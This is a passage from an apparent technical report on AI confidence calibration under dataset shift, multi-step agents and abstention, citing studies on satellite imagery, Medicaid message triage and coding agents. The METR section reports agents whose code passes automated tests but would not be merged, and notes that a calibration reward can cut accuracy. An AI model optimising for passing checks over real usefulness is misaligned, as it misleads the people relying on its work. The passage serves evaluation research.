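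In that study temperature scaling mostly made no difference under cloud. Hekler and colleagues found cases in which it made calibration worse. They compared three newer image models with three older ones on the ImageNet photographs and on 95 artificially damaged versions of them. On undamaged photographs the newer models were underconfident, and temperature scaling helped them a great deal, cutting the ECE of one, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But at the two highest levels of damage, every correction they tried made the calibration of another newer model, EVA, worse. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5.

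The likely reason is that two errors had been cancelling out. Damage to an image tends to raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, which brings the two closer together if the model is underconfident. Suppose a two-class model is 75% confident on ordinary images and right 85% of the time. The temperature fitted to those images is about 0.63, which raises confidence from 75% to 85%. On damaged images, the uncorrected model might be 70% confident and right 65% of the time, a gap of 5 points. The same temperature raises that confidence to 79%, widening the gap to 14 points.

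Corrections raised EVA's ECE even on new, undamaged photographs collected by ImageNet's own procedure. They improved ConvNeXt's calibration on those photographs but not on a set chosen for its difficulty, while two of the older models improved on both. Developers also can't assume that a newer model will be underconfident in their own field. When Hekler and colleagues retrained two of the newer models on images of skin lesions, calibration got worse as damage to the images increased, as it had for older models.

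Some methods make confidence more accurate when the data changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under changes that occur in practice, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples prepared with a different stain, and photographs from new places. For single models, the most reliable improvement came from adding unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten images, to the held-back images used to fit the confidence adjustment. Temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. The texture pictures probably lower the fitted confidence everywhere, which would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration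 on familiar data.

Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Under shift, it worked best when temperature scaling was applied to each model before averaging. Adding texture images as well often made the result worse. Classifiers built on foundation models, which are large models already trained on broad collections of images, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever correction was used.

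Lehmann and colleagues saw smaller benefits under their heavier cloud. Averaging five classifiers reduced the error for most models, but much of it remained. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A developer who expects cloud on one day in a hundred would probably reject that trade-off, while one who flies over the tropics in the rainy season might accept it. Both need to know how common cloud will be, and a benchmark of clean images doesn't measure that.

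### Two thousand messages from Medicaid patients

Shifts in text are harder to notice than visible ones, such as a cloud. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that read patients' text messages and flag hazards, such as a possible overdose or a complication of pregnancy. It used 2,000 messages from 1,679 people in Virginia, Washington and Ohio enrolled in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled each message without seeing any tool's output, and found hazards in 165 of them (8.25%).

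The team also had 41 messages that physicians had written as test cases, and 27 of them (65.9%) were hazards. It makes sense to include many hazards in a test set, since 41 realistic messages would contain only three or four. But the scripted messages were also written differently from real ones. Real patients used simpler language, and 59.1% of their messages contained colloquialisms, compared with 19.5% of the scripted ones. The physicians used more abbreviations and left more to context.

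The tools ranged from keyword rules to three large language models, which the team told to put patient safety first and escalate when in doubt. The team ran each language model with and without eight similar, labelled messages as examples.

| Share of hazards caught | 27 scripted hazards | 165 real hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with examples | 100% | 21.8% |
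| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with examples | 100% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples | 74.1% | 2.4% |

A team that tested only on the scripted messages would have added the labelled examples and concluded that two of the models catch every hazard. On real messages, those two models caught fewer hazards with the examples than without them. The small size of the scripted set doesn't explain the difference. By the rule of three, a model that catches all 27 scripted hazards could still have a miss rate as high as about 11%, but with the examples GPT-5.5 missed 74% of the real hazards and Claude missed 78%. Basu and colleagues suggest that the examples were informative for textbook descriptions of a hazard but much less so for the way these patients write. Newer language models may catch more, but a clinic would have to test them on its own patients'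 messages to know.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

Hazards are not equally common in the scripted and real messages. This difference, called label shift, would make a confidence figure wrong even if the language were the same. Basu and colleagues calibrated their tools on real messages, but suppose a developer calibrates a tool on the scripted ones, and it gives one message an 80% chance of being a hazard. A real message that looks the same to the tool would therefore have a different chance of being a hazard.

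Bayes' rule is easiest to apply using odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Before anyone reads a scripted message, the odds that it is a hazard are 27 to 14, or 1.93. The content of the message therefore multiplies the odds by 4 / 1.93, or about 2.07. For a real message, the starting odds are 165 to 1,835, or 0.090. Multiplying by 2.07 gives 0.186, a probability of about 16%.

In general, if f is the frequency of the outcome,

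new odds = old odds × [f_new / (1 − f_new)] / [f_old / (1 − f_old)]

For the move from scripted to real messages, the formula gives:

| Calibrated confidence on scripted messages | Correct confidence on real messages |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 99% | 82% |

A temperature fitted on the scripted messages could not make this correction, because it moves every confidence either towards 50% or away from it. When the outcome is rarer, every confidence should be lower.

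The formula assumes that only the mix has changed, and that hazards and harmless messages are each as easy to classify in one set as in the other. The different language makes that doubtful, and the results can be used to check it. Neither a tool's sensitivity (the share of hazards it catches) nor its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages it flags) depends on how common hazards are, so both should have stayed about the same if only the mix had changed. For Claude Opus 4.7 without examples, sensitivity fell from 81.5% to 29.7%. Its reported scores imply that it flagged 6 of the 14 harmless scripted messages (43%), compared with 13% of the harmless real ones. Fourteen messages are too few for a precise rate, but the fall in sensitivity is far too large to be chance.

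The two changes happened to largely offset each other in the share of flagged messages that were hazards. Among the scripted messages that Claude flagged, that share was 79% (22 of 28). The formula predicted that it would drop to about 15% on real messages, and it dropped to 17%. Someone who labelled only the flagged messages would have concluded that the correction worked, even though the share of hazards that Claude missed had risen from 19% to 70%.

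### What the tools could do with a clinician's help

Basu and colleagues decided in advance that a tool working without a physician had to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless messages. They based this target on the trial of an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease, which reached 87% and 91% on the equivalent measures. No tool met the target, and neither did any of the 217 combined votes or 156 two-step sequences they tried. The best-balanced single tool reached 59% on both measures, compared with the 50% expected from flagging half the messages at random. The best-balanced vote, which flagged a message if at least three of the 13 tools did, caught 68.5% of hazards and correctly passed 57.5% of harmless messages.

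One of the tools was a controller trained by reinforcement learning, with missed hazards penalized 25 times as heavily as false alarms. It flagged 1,828 of the 2,000 messages and caught 154 of the 165 hazards. Under that penalty, flagging a message has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 26, or about 4%. About 8% of the messages contained hazards, so a controller that can barely tell messages apart should flag nearly all of them. When the team ran the same controller with a threshold they had tuned for high sensitivity on a separate set of messages, it caught only 4 of the 165 hazards.

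Moving the threshold changed which kind of error the controller made, but not how well it separated hazards from harmless messages. The controller's AUC was 0.56, where random guessing scores 0.5. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) notes that calibration alone cannot fix errors in how a system ranks its cases.

The tools that gave probabilities were also visibly miscalibrated on the 2,000 messages, even though the team had calibrated them on other real messages. Basu and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the two sets. But both sets came from the same service over the same period, and the team appears to have divided them at random, so the small number of hazards in the calibration set may have contributed. At a frequency of 8.25%, its 710 messages would have included only about 59.

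The second target allowed a clinician to review every flagged message, and asked only that the tools catch at least 80% of hazards. Two arrangements that met it were:

| Per 1,000 messages | Messages the clinician reads | Hazards caught | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple word-based model with a low threshold | 729 | 70.5 | 12 |
| Any message that at least two of the 13 tools flag | 878 | 77.5 | 5 |

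Without a tool, clinicians would read all 1,000 messages. The simple model lets them skip 271, of which about 12 contain a hazard. Skipping 271 at random would miss about 22 hazards, so the model does help. But a flagged message has a 9.7% chance of being a hazard, barely above the 8.25% for any message. The simple model's figures are probably a little too good, because the team searched for its threshold on the same 2,000 messages.

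Basu and colleagues conclude that such tools should work only with clinician review. Their results support the need for review more strongly than they support the tools, because the study did not measure how much time clinicians would save or what they could do with that time. Each tool also received only a single message, whereas errors in confidence can build up over a conversation or a chain of actions.

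### Auditing confidence slice by slice

A tool's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be far too high for one group. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence. For 950 of them, from patients who write in standard English, it is right 874 times, or 92%. For the other 50, from patients who write in a dialect, it is right 26 times, or 52%. Overall it is right 900 times out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero. Even if a tester computes the gap between confidence and accuracy for each group and then takes the weighted average, the result is only 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.038, about the same as the satellite models had on clean images. An audit therefore has to report the gap for each group of cases, with its direction and margin of error.

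Testers should choose the slices before they see any results, starting from the operating conditions in the claim. Otherwise they can keep dividing the data until a problem appears or disappears.

| Slice by | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Site and season | The outcome is rarer or more common than in the fitting data |
| Camera, scanner, weather or writing style | The inputs look different |
| Age, sex, ethnicity and language | One group of people bears most of the errors |
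| Type of hazard | The tool catches common emergencies and misses rare ones |
| Level of confidence | The predictions nobody checks are the ones that are wrong |

The cases should be a random sample from the setting where the system will work, labelled by people who cannot see its output. The sample must include cases the system did not flag. If testers label extra cases from a small group, they have to reduce that group's weight when they calculate overall figures.

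The number of labelled cases depends on how large an error the testers need to detect. For a group of predictions with confidence p, the number needed to measure accuracy to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

| Confidence to check | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96 | 384 | 1,067 |
| 80% | 61 | 246 | 683 |
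| 90% | 35 | 138 | 384 |

These numbers apply to each slice at each level of confidence, so measuring five sites at three levels each to within 5 points would take a few thousand labels.

Sensitivity takes more work to measure, because only the hazards count. To measure a sensitivity of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, testers need about 61 hazards, which at a frequency of 8.25% means labelling about 745 messages from each slice. For a group that sends 5% of all messages, testers would have to label almost 15,000 messages if they sampled from the whole service, but only about 745 if they sampled within the group.

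Basu and colleagues marked any group with fewer than 30 hazards as too small for reliable conclusions. Even with 30 hazards, estimates are imprecise. If a tool catches 24 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 61% to 92%. Hispanic patients made up 3.7% of the people in the study, so their messages would contain about six hazards if hazards occurred at the average rate. A tool that caught all six could still miss more than a third of hazards in that group.

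Checking many slices also produces false alarms. If a tool is well calibrated in all 20 slices, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Testers should repeat a failed test on fresh cases before acting on the result, unless waiting would put people at risk.

When a slice fails again, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate help show what kind of correction it needs. If both match the benchmark and only the frequency of the outcome has changed, the odds formula may be enough, though measuring a frequency of about 8% to within 2 points takes roughly 730 labelled messages. If the sensitivity or false-alarm rate has changed, as it did for the Medicaid messages, the formula is unsafe, and the developers need new labelled cases from that slice to refit the confidence or retrain the model. Until then, a person should handle those cases.

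The stage gate can make the developer responsible for dealing with small samples. It might require that the 95% interval for accuracy among predictions with at least 90% confidence has a lower end of 85% or higher in every slice. If 28 of 30 such predictions in a slice were correct, the slice would fail because the lower end of its interval is 78%. The developer can then label more cases from that slice or remove it from the operating conditions.

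## Confidence in systems that act over many steps

The tools that sorted Medicaid messages judged each message separately, so a mistake on one did not affect the next. A robot or a language-model agent takes a series of actions, and each action changes the situation it faces next. People can therefore misjudge its chance of completing a task even when its confidence in each step is accurate. Suppose an agent is 99% confident at each of 100 steps and right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, but if the errors are independent, it will complete only about 37% of its tasks.

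### How errors grow when a policy imitates an expert

In imitation learning, developers train a policy to copy the actions of an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings. Ross and Bagnell worked out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) how much damage small copying errors can do. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. Each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and J is the expected total cost of the task. Then

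J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T arises because the policy can leave the expert's path at any of T steps. The other comes from the worst case after it leaves, in which every remaining step incurs a loss of 1. The bound allows for this case because the policy may then be in a situation that appears nowhere in the recordings.

Take a policy with a 0.1% chance of leaving the path at each step:

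| Steps in the task | Expected bad steps if it recovers at once | Expected bad steps if it never recovers | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Lengthening a run from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the number of bad steps by 10 if the policy recovers from its mistakes and by about 90 if it doesn't. Without recovery, the growth slows after that only because a run of 1,000 steps can't contain more than 1,000 bad ones.

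The result is an upper limit, and many systems do better. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can steer back if its training data included cars doing so. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger for collecting such data. The policy acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the developers retrain the policy on those answers. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at limited cost, the extra cost then grows in proportion to T, with ε now measured on the situations the policy itself reaches. The drawback is that developers have to let an unfinished policy make mistakes, so they usually do this in a simulator or with a person ready to take over.

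An open-loop test measures the error rate ε only in situations the expert encountered, so testers can't multiply it by the length of the task to predict how often the system will fail. For that, they need closed-loop runs as long as the real task.

### When several value estimates agree

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions using value estimates, which are predictions of the total future reward after each possible action. A single estimate doesn't show how reliable it is, so developers often train several networks on the same experience, with different random starting weights and sometimes different samples of the data. They use the spread of the networks' estimates as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. Osband and colleagues used this idea in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) to make agents explore actions whose values were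 uncertain.

Suppose a warehouse robot has five networks that each estimate the value of an action. For reaching into a familiar shelf, their estimates are 8.2, 7.9, 8.0, 8.1 and 7.8, with a standard deviation of 0.14. For an unusual stack of boxes, they are 9, 3, 6, 1 and 7, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The robot's designers could make it stop and call a person whenever the standard deviation exceeds some limit.

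Agreement among the networks is a much weaker reason for confidence than disagreement is for caution. The networks share their training data and usually their design, so they can make the same mistakes. If the robot has only worked on dry floors, all five networks may have learned to ignore how the floor looks, and they will then all give a wet floor a value near 8. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer described an extreme case in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the agent has never received a reward, every network can learn to predict zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never been. They added a different fixed random function to each network, so that the estimates differ until data brings them together. The policy adds to the problem because it picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions that all the networks overrate.

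Testers can use held-back situations to check whether the spread rises before the agent fails. They also have to compare the spread with actual outcomes, because a standard deviation of 2.9 units of reward does not give the probability of failure.

### Confidence halfway through a long search

Language-model agents can state a confidence at each step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on research questions that take many web searches to answer. They ran five models on 646 questions from three benchmarks, eight times per question, with up to 80 searches and page visits in each run. At every step, the agent stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100.

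| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 77% | 65% |
| Actual success rate | 31% | 31% |
| ECE | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.85 |

At both points, the ECE almost exactly equals the difference between average confidence and the success rate. That happens only when no group of predictions is underconfident, so the agents were overconfident at essentially every confidence level. Lowering all the confidence estimates could remove much of this error, but it would not help the agents tell successful runs from failed ones. Their AUC at the halfway point was 0.60, which is close to guessing.

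Li and colleagues also tried four measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and classifiers that combined those measures with stated confidence. Halfway through, none did better than stated confidence alone. Even 90% of the way through, every signal had an average AUC below 0.70.

Their explanation is that the agents keep changing direction. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence. It reported 60% when it switched to the Nobel Prize clue and 55% when it combined the clues. The next page it opened was about Francis Bartels, the correct answer, and its confidence rose sharply to 85%. The earlier figures described searches that the agent then abandoned. On BrowseComp, the English-language web-search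 benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. The true figures are probably higher, because a manual check found that the counting software missed about a quarter of the switches.

The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since steps after the last switch are also nearer the end, when the agent has more evidence. Results from coding tasks make the explanation more convincing. In those tasks, earlier commands change files and restrict what the agent can do later, and agents switched less often. Stated confidence halfway through had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

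Confidence early in a run is a weak predictor of the outcome, so intervening early stops many runs that would have succeeded. On average, 62% of the research runs failed. The reported rates imply that stopping every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would stop about 93 runs in 100, including 33 that would have succeeded. Applied at the end, the same rule would flag about 54 runs, only 6 of them successful. Restarting the task after a low final confidence also gave better accuracy for the same number of steps than making the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence dropped. An agent that only reads web pages can always start again, but confidence at the end comes too late for one that has already refunded a customer or deleted a file.

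### Search tools and code interpreters

An agent's tools also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small language model in three arrangements: without tools, with tools it was told to use, and with tools it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. They averaged the model's confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions it got wrong in all three arrangements.

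| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tools | Told to use tools | Trained to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Web search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, which shows the agent that something is wrong. But a search engine nearly always returns results, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer.

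The evidence for this is still thin. It comes from one model with 3 billion parameters, tested with the search tool on factual questions and the code tool on mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference. Running code also left the model nearly 90% confident in answers that were wrong. Still, testers should audit calibration separately for runs that relied on searching and runs that included a check.

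### Fitting a calibrator to whole runs

One remedy is to leave the agent unchanged and add a second, much simpler model that takes the record of each finished run as input. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 numbers from the probabilities the language model had given to each word it produced. Some describe how confidence changed from step to step and how unstable it was within a step. Others describe the first and last steps, or the length of the run. They then trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability, to predict whether the run had succeeded. A model this small can learn from a few hundred runs. On one benchmark, its error was lower and steadier than that of neural networks trained on the same 100 to 400 runs.

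The team used six language models and eight benchmarks, covering factual questions, mathematics, science and general assistant tasks. These are results for the version that selects the most useful of the 48 numbers:

| | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of calibrator | AUC of stated confidence | AUC of calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
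| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell by 95% while the AUC barely changed, so the calibrator probably learned mostly how rarely the agent succeeds there. The ECE of 0.031 may also be more precise than the labels allow. Another language model judged whether each answer was right, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time, so the measured success rate could be off by more than 3 percentage points.

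Like temperature scaling, the calibrator can do worse on cases unlike those it was fitted on. A calibrator fitted on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.070. On GPQA its ECE was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator fitted there. One fitted on a multiple-choice benchmark had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. Fitting a calibrator on seven benchmarks together helped. Its ECE on the eighth, a set of assistant tasks called GAIA, was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself, though the one fitted on GAIA was better at telling successes from failures. All eight benchmarks end in an answer that a judge can mark, so these results don't cover agents that make lasting changes. The method also needs word probabilities that some companies don't release.

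### Training confidence against the eventual outcome

The other remedy changes the agent. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent attempt each task several times, and then rewarded the confidence c it had stated at every step according to whether that attempt succeeded (Y = 1) or failed (Y = 0):

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

The agent gets the highest average score by stating the true probability of success. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, stating 20% confidence gives an average score of 0.84, while stating 90% gives 0.35. Judging each step against the final outcome also avoids having to decide whether the step itself was correct, which is often impossible when many routes lead to the goal.

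In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this training reduced the ECE of a model with 7 billion parameters from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Task success stayed at about 20%. Much of the improvement came from learning how often the agent fails. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts are longer, and a constant confidence of 5.7% would have given an ECE of zero.

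More usefully, the agent also learned to recognise which tasks were too hard. Before training, it gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks checked. Afterwards, its first confidence figures separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training had made no detectable difference in ALFWorld, but it helped over the first few steps in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games.

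The tests covered three text environments. In the third, a simulated online shop, the live results were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. On recorded runs from the shop, the AUC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. Scores on recorded runs need careful interpretation, however, because long runs usually fail. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUC of 0.79 to 0.86 on recordings from the three environments, and it did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of them.

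Rewarding an agent for calibration can also make it less accurate. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents on a reward that combined correctness with confidence. One version gave correct and wrong answers the same reward when the agent stated zero confidence. With this version, the smallest model's expected calibration error (ECE) on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Another version, which always rewarded correct answers more than wrong ones, kept accuracy at 46% with an ECE of 0.303, so testers who looked only at ECE would choose the less accurate agent.

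### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Both remedies fit confidence to whatever outcome the developers label as success. For coding agents, that outcome is often code that passes automated tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has compared passing these tests with what software projects need.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts and judged that none was ready to be added to the project's code. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original developer had spent on a task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most lacked proper documentation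 or formatting.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, reviewed 296 contributions by five models and 47 human contributions that the projects had already merged. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted 68% of the human contributions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which means a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' work that passed the automated tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The maintainers rejected some contributions for style, but others because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something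 else.

If an agent is 80% confident in each of a group of contributions and 80% of them pass the tests, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero when passing is the outcome. If maintainers would merge only half of those that pass, 40% of the group is usable and the agent's confidence is 40 points too high. Lowering every confidence estimate would correct the average but might not identify the contributions worth merging. In the 2025 review, missing documentation and poor formatting were about as common in work that passed the tests as in work that failed, but 15 attempts are only weak evidence.

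The 2026 figures probably overstate the difficulty an agent would have in everyday use. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally can. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. However, the comparison also favored the agents in one way, because the maintainers ignored missing tests. To find out how its own agent does, a team should have the people who would use the work judge a random sample of it, including some that failed the tests.

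### What to log and score at each step

Testers can't reconstruct most of this information afterwards, so they should decide what to record before the first run.

| Record at each step | What it allows testers to check |
|---|---|
| The step number and everything the agent could see | Whether it has reached unfamiliar situations |
| Its stated confidence, before the result of the action arrives | Whether it could predict failure without hindsight |
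| Word probabilities, or each separate value estimate | Whether another signal works better than stated confidence |
| The tool it used and what came back, including errors | Whether searching raises confidence without raising accuracy |
| Any change of plan | Whether earlier confidence referred to an abandoned approach |
| The action, and whether anyone can undo it | When a person would have to step in |

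At the end of each run, testers should record the result of the automated check and, for a random sample, the judgement of someone who would use the work. They should also record how long any repair took.

Testers should score confidence separately at the first step, over the first few steps and at the end, reporting both ECE and AUC each time. The halfway point is convenient for research, but a rule for stopping live runs has to use the step number because nobody watching a run knows when it is halfway. As Hathidara's comparisons show, testers should also compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and the same step, to find out whether the agent can tell that an attempt is going badly or only that the task is hard. They should also score a predictor that uses only the step number, to check whether the agent's confidence predicts the outcome any better.

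The steps of a run share one outcome, so they aren't independent cases. Checking a confidence of 90% to within 5 points therefore requires 138 different tasks, even if each run supplies 40 confidence figures. Comparisons within a task also require repeated attempts, and only tasks with both a success and a failure are useful. Hathidara had at most 20 such tasks for any version of the ALFWorld agent, too few to detect a modest improvement.

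For an agent that can do lasting harm, the most important confidence score is the one just before its first irreversible action. A stage gate could hold that score to the same standard as confidence within a slice of cases, with the people who will rely on the result judging success.

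## Correcting confidence and deciding when to abstain

When an audit shows that a system's confidence is wrong in a new setting, the team can correct the confidence, have the system abstain on doubtful cases, or do both. The corrections available depend on what data the team has from the new setting.

| Data from the new setting | Correction | What must be true | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
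| None | Average several models | The models make different mistakes on unfamiliar cases | They agree on cases they get wrong |
| None | Train on altered inputs | Real changes resemble the alterations | Calibration improves on artificial changes but not at a real new site |
| None | Lower the confidence of cases unlike the training data | Errors become more common as cases become less familiar | Accuracy falls while cases still look familiar |
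| Inputs without labels | Reweight the old cases | Each input still has the same chance of each outcome, and the old data include every kind of new case | A few old cases carry most of the weight |
| Labelled cases | Refit the correction | The labels are a random sample, and conditions stay the same long enough to use them | The gap between confidence and accuracy reopens on the newest labels |

### With no data from the new setting

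An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained for the same task. Suppose three models classify a blurred road sign and give "stop" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 40%. The average is 75%, so the disagreement lowers the confidence. If all three make the same mistake with similar confidence, averaging won't correct it.

The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Averaging models' predictions helped in the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, but they cite earlier studies in which ensembles were not always better calibrated than their members. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of six models that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. For the camera-based detector, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct detections was 9.1 points with the ensemble and 8.6 with a single uncorrected model. The ensemble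 also detected objects less accurately, because combining the six sets of boxes often merged neighbouring objects such as traffic cones. Running six models also takes about six times the computing, and a car has limited computing power.

Developers can instead change how the model is trained. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to do this in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. One of them, AugMix, trains a model on mixtures of distorted images. It reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on artificially damaged photographs from 0.235 to 0.110, so a team that tested only on such photographs would have chosen it. But on tissue slides from hospitals absent from the training data, it raised the ECE from 0.122 to 0.170, and accuracy fell from 87% to 71%.

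Zhang and colleagues' own method removes fine detail from some of the training images so that the model relies more on shapes. It also adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on the original images. The model's ECE was only 0.024 on the hospital slides. It was 0.063 on pictures in familiar visual styles and 0.204 on a style the model had not trained on. That is better than the 0.365 that ordinary training gave on the unfamiliar style, but a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy is still too large for anyone to rely on the confidence.

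The length of training also affects calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that three quite different models were best calibrated early in training, and that further training added little accuracy while increasing the ECE. They measured this on familiar data, so the result doesn't show that an earlier version of a model performs better when the data shift.

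The third option measures how familiar each case is. Beemelmanns and colleagues recorded the detector's internal description of every object it had correctly found in training, and modeled how common each kind of description was. They then adjusted the confidence for each new object according to how unusual its description was. They combined this with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near that level on held-out cases while keeping the cases in the same order.

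| Average gap between confidence and correct detections | Trained in Boston, tested in Singapore | Artificially damaged camera images |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.101 | 0.130 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 0.036 | 0.072 |

Familiarity removed almost a third of the remaining error in Singapore but very little on damaged images. It also can't help when familiar inputs take on a new meaning, as the parcel messages did when fraudsters copied them.

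### With unlabelled cases

Unlabelled inputs from the new setting are often easy to collect. Testers can use them to see which kinds of case have become more common, and reweight the old labelled cases to match.

The earlier tool always reported 90% confidence but was right on 92% of 950 messages in standard English and 52% of 50 in dialect. If half the messages at a new clinic are in dialect, each dialect case gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and each standard one a weight of 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53. The weighted accuracy is 72%, so the tool should report 72% confidence at the new clinic instead of 90%. This correction requires no new labels, but it assumes that the tool is still right on 52% of dialect messages.

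When the difference between old and new cases isn't a single known property, testers can train a second model to tell them apart. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a case with an 80% predicted probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes this method and a shortcut for hospitals. If two hospitals' patients differ only in the share with some sensitive characteristic, one hospital can send the other its share without revealing which patients have the characteristic, and the other can calculate the weights from the two shares.

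Large weights make the result fragile. A common estimate of how many equally weighted cases would give the same precision is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the dialect example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / 5,263, or 190, so the team's 1,000 labelled cases give an estimate for the new clinic about as precise as one from 190 cases. If the old data had contained only two dialect messages, the estimate would have depended almost entirely on those two. If it had contained none, reweighting would have been impossible. When only the frequency of the outcome has changed, the odds formula for label shift corrects for the change.

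### With fresh labels

With labelled cases from the new setting, the team can refit a temperature, or any other correction, directly. This works whatever has changed, including the relation between inputs and outcomes, but it takes the most work. The labels can also arrive too late. If a hospital predicts readmission within 30 days, its newest labels describe patients it discharged at least a month ago, so a correction fitted to them will be out of date if conditions change faster than that. The team should hold back some of the new labels to check the refitted confidence.

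### Conformal prediction

All these methods are meant to make a single confidence score accurate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, instead produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

1. Set aside labelled cases that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
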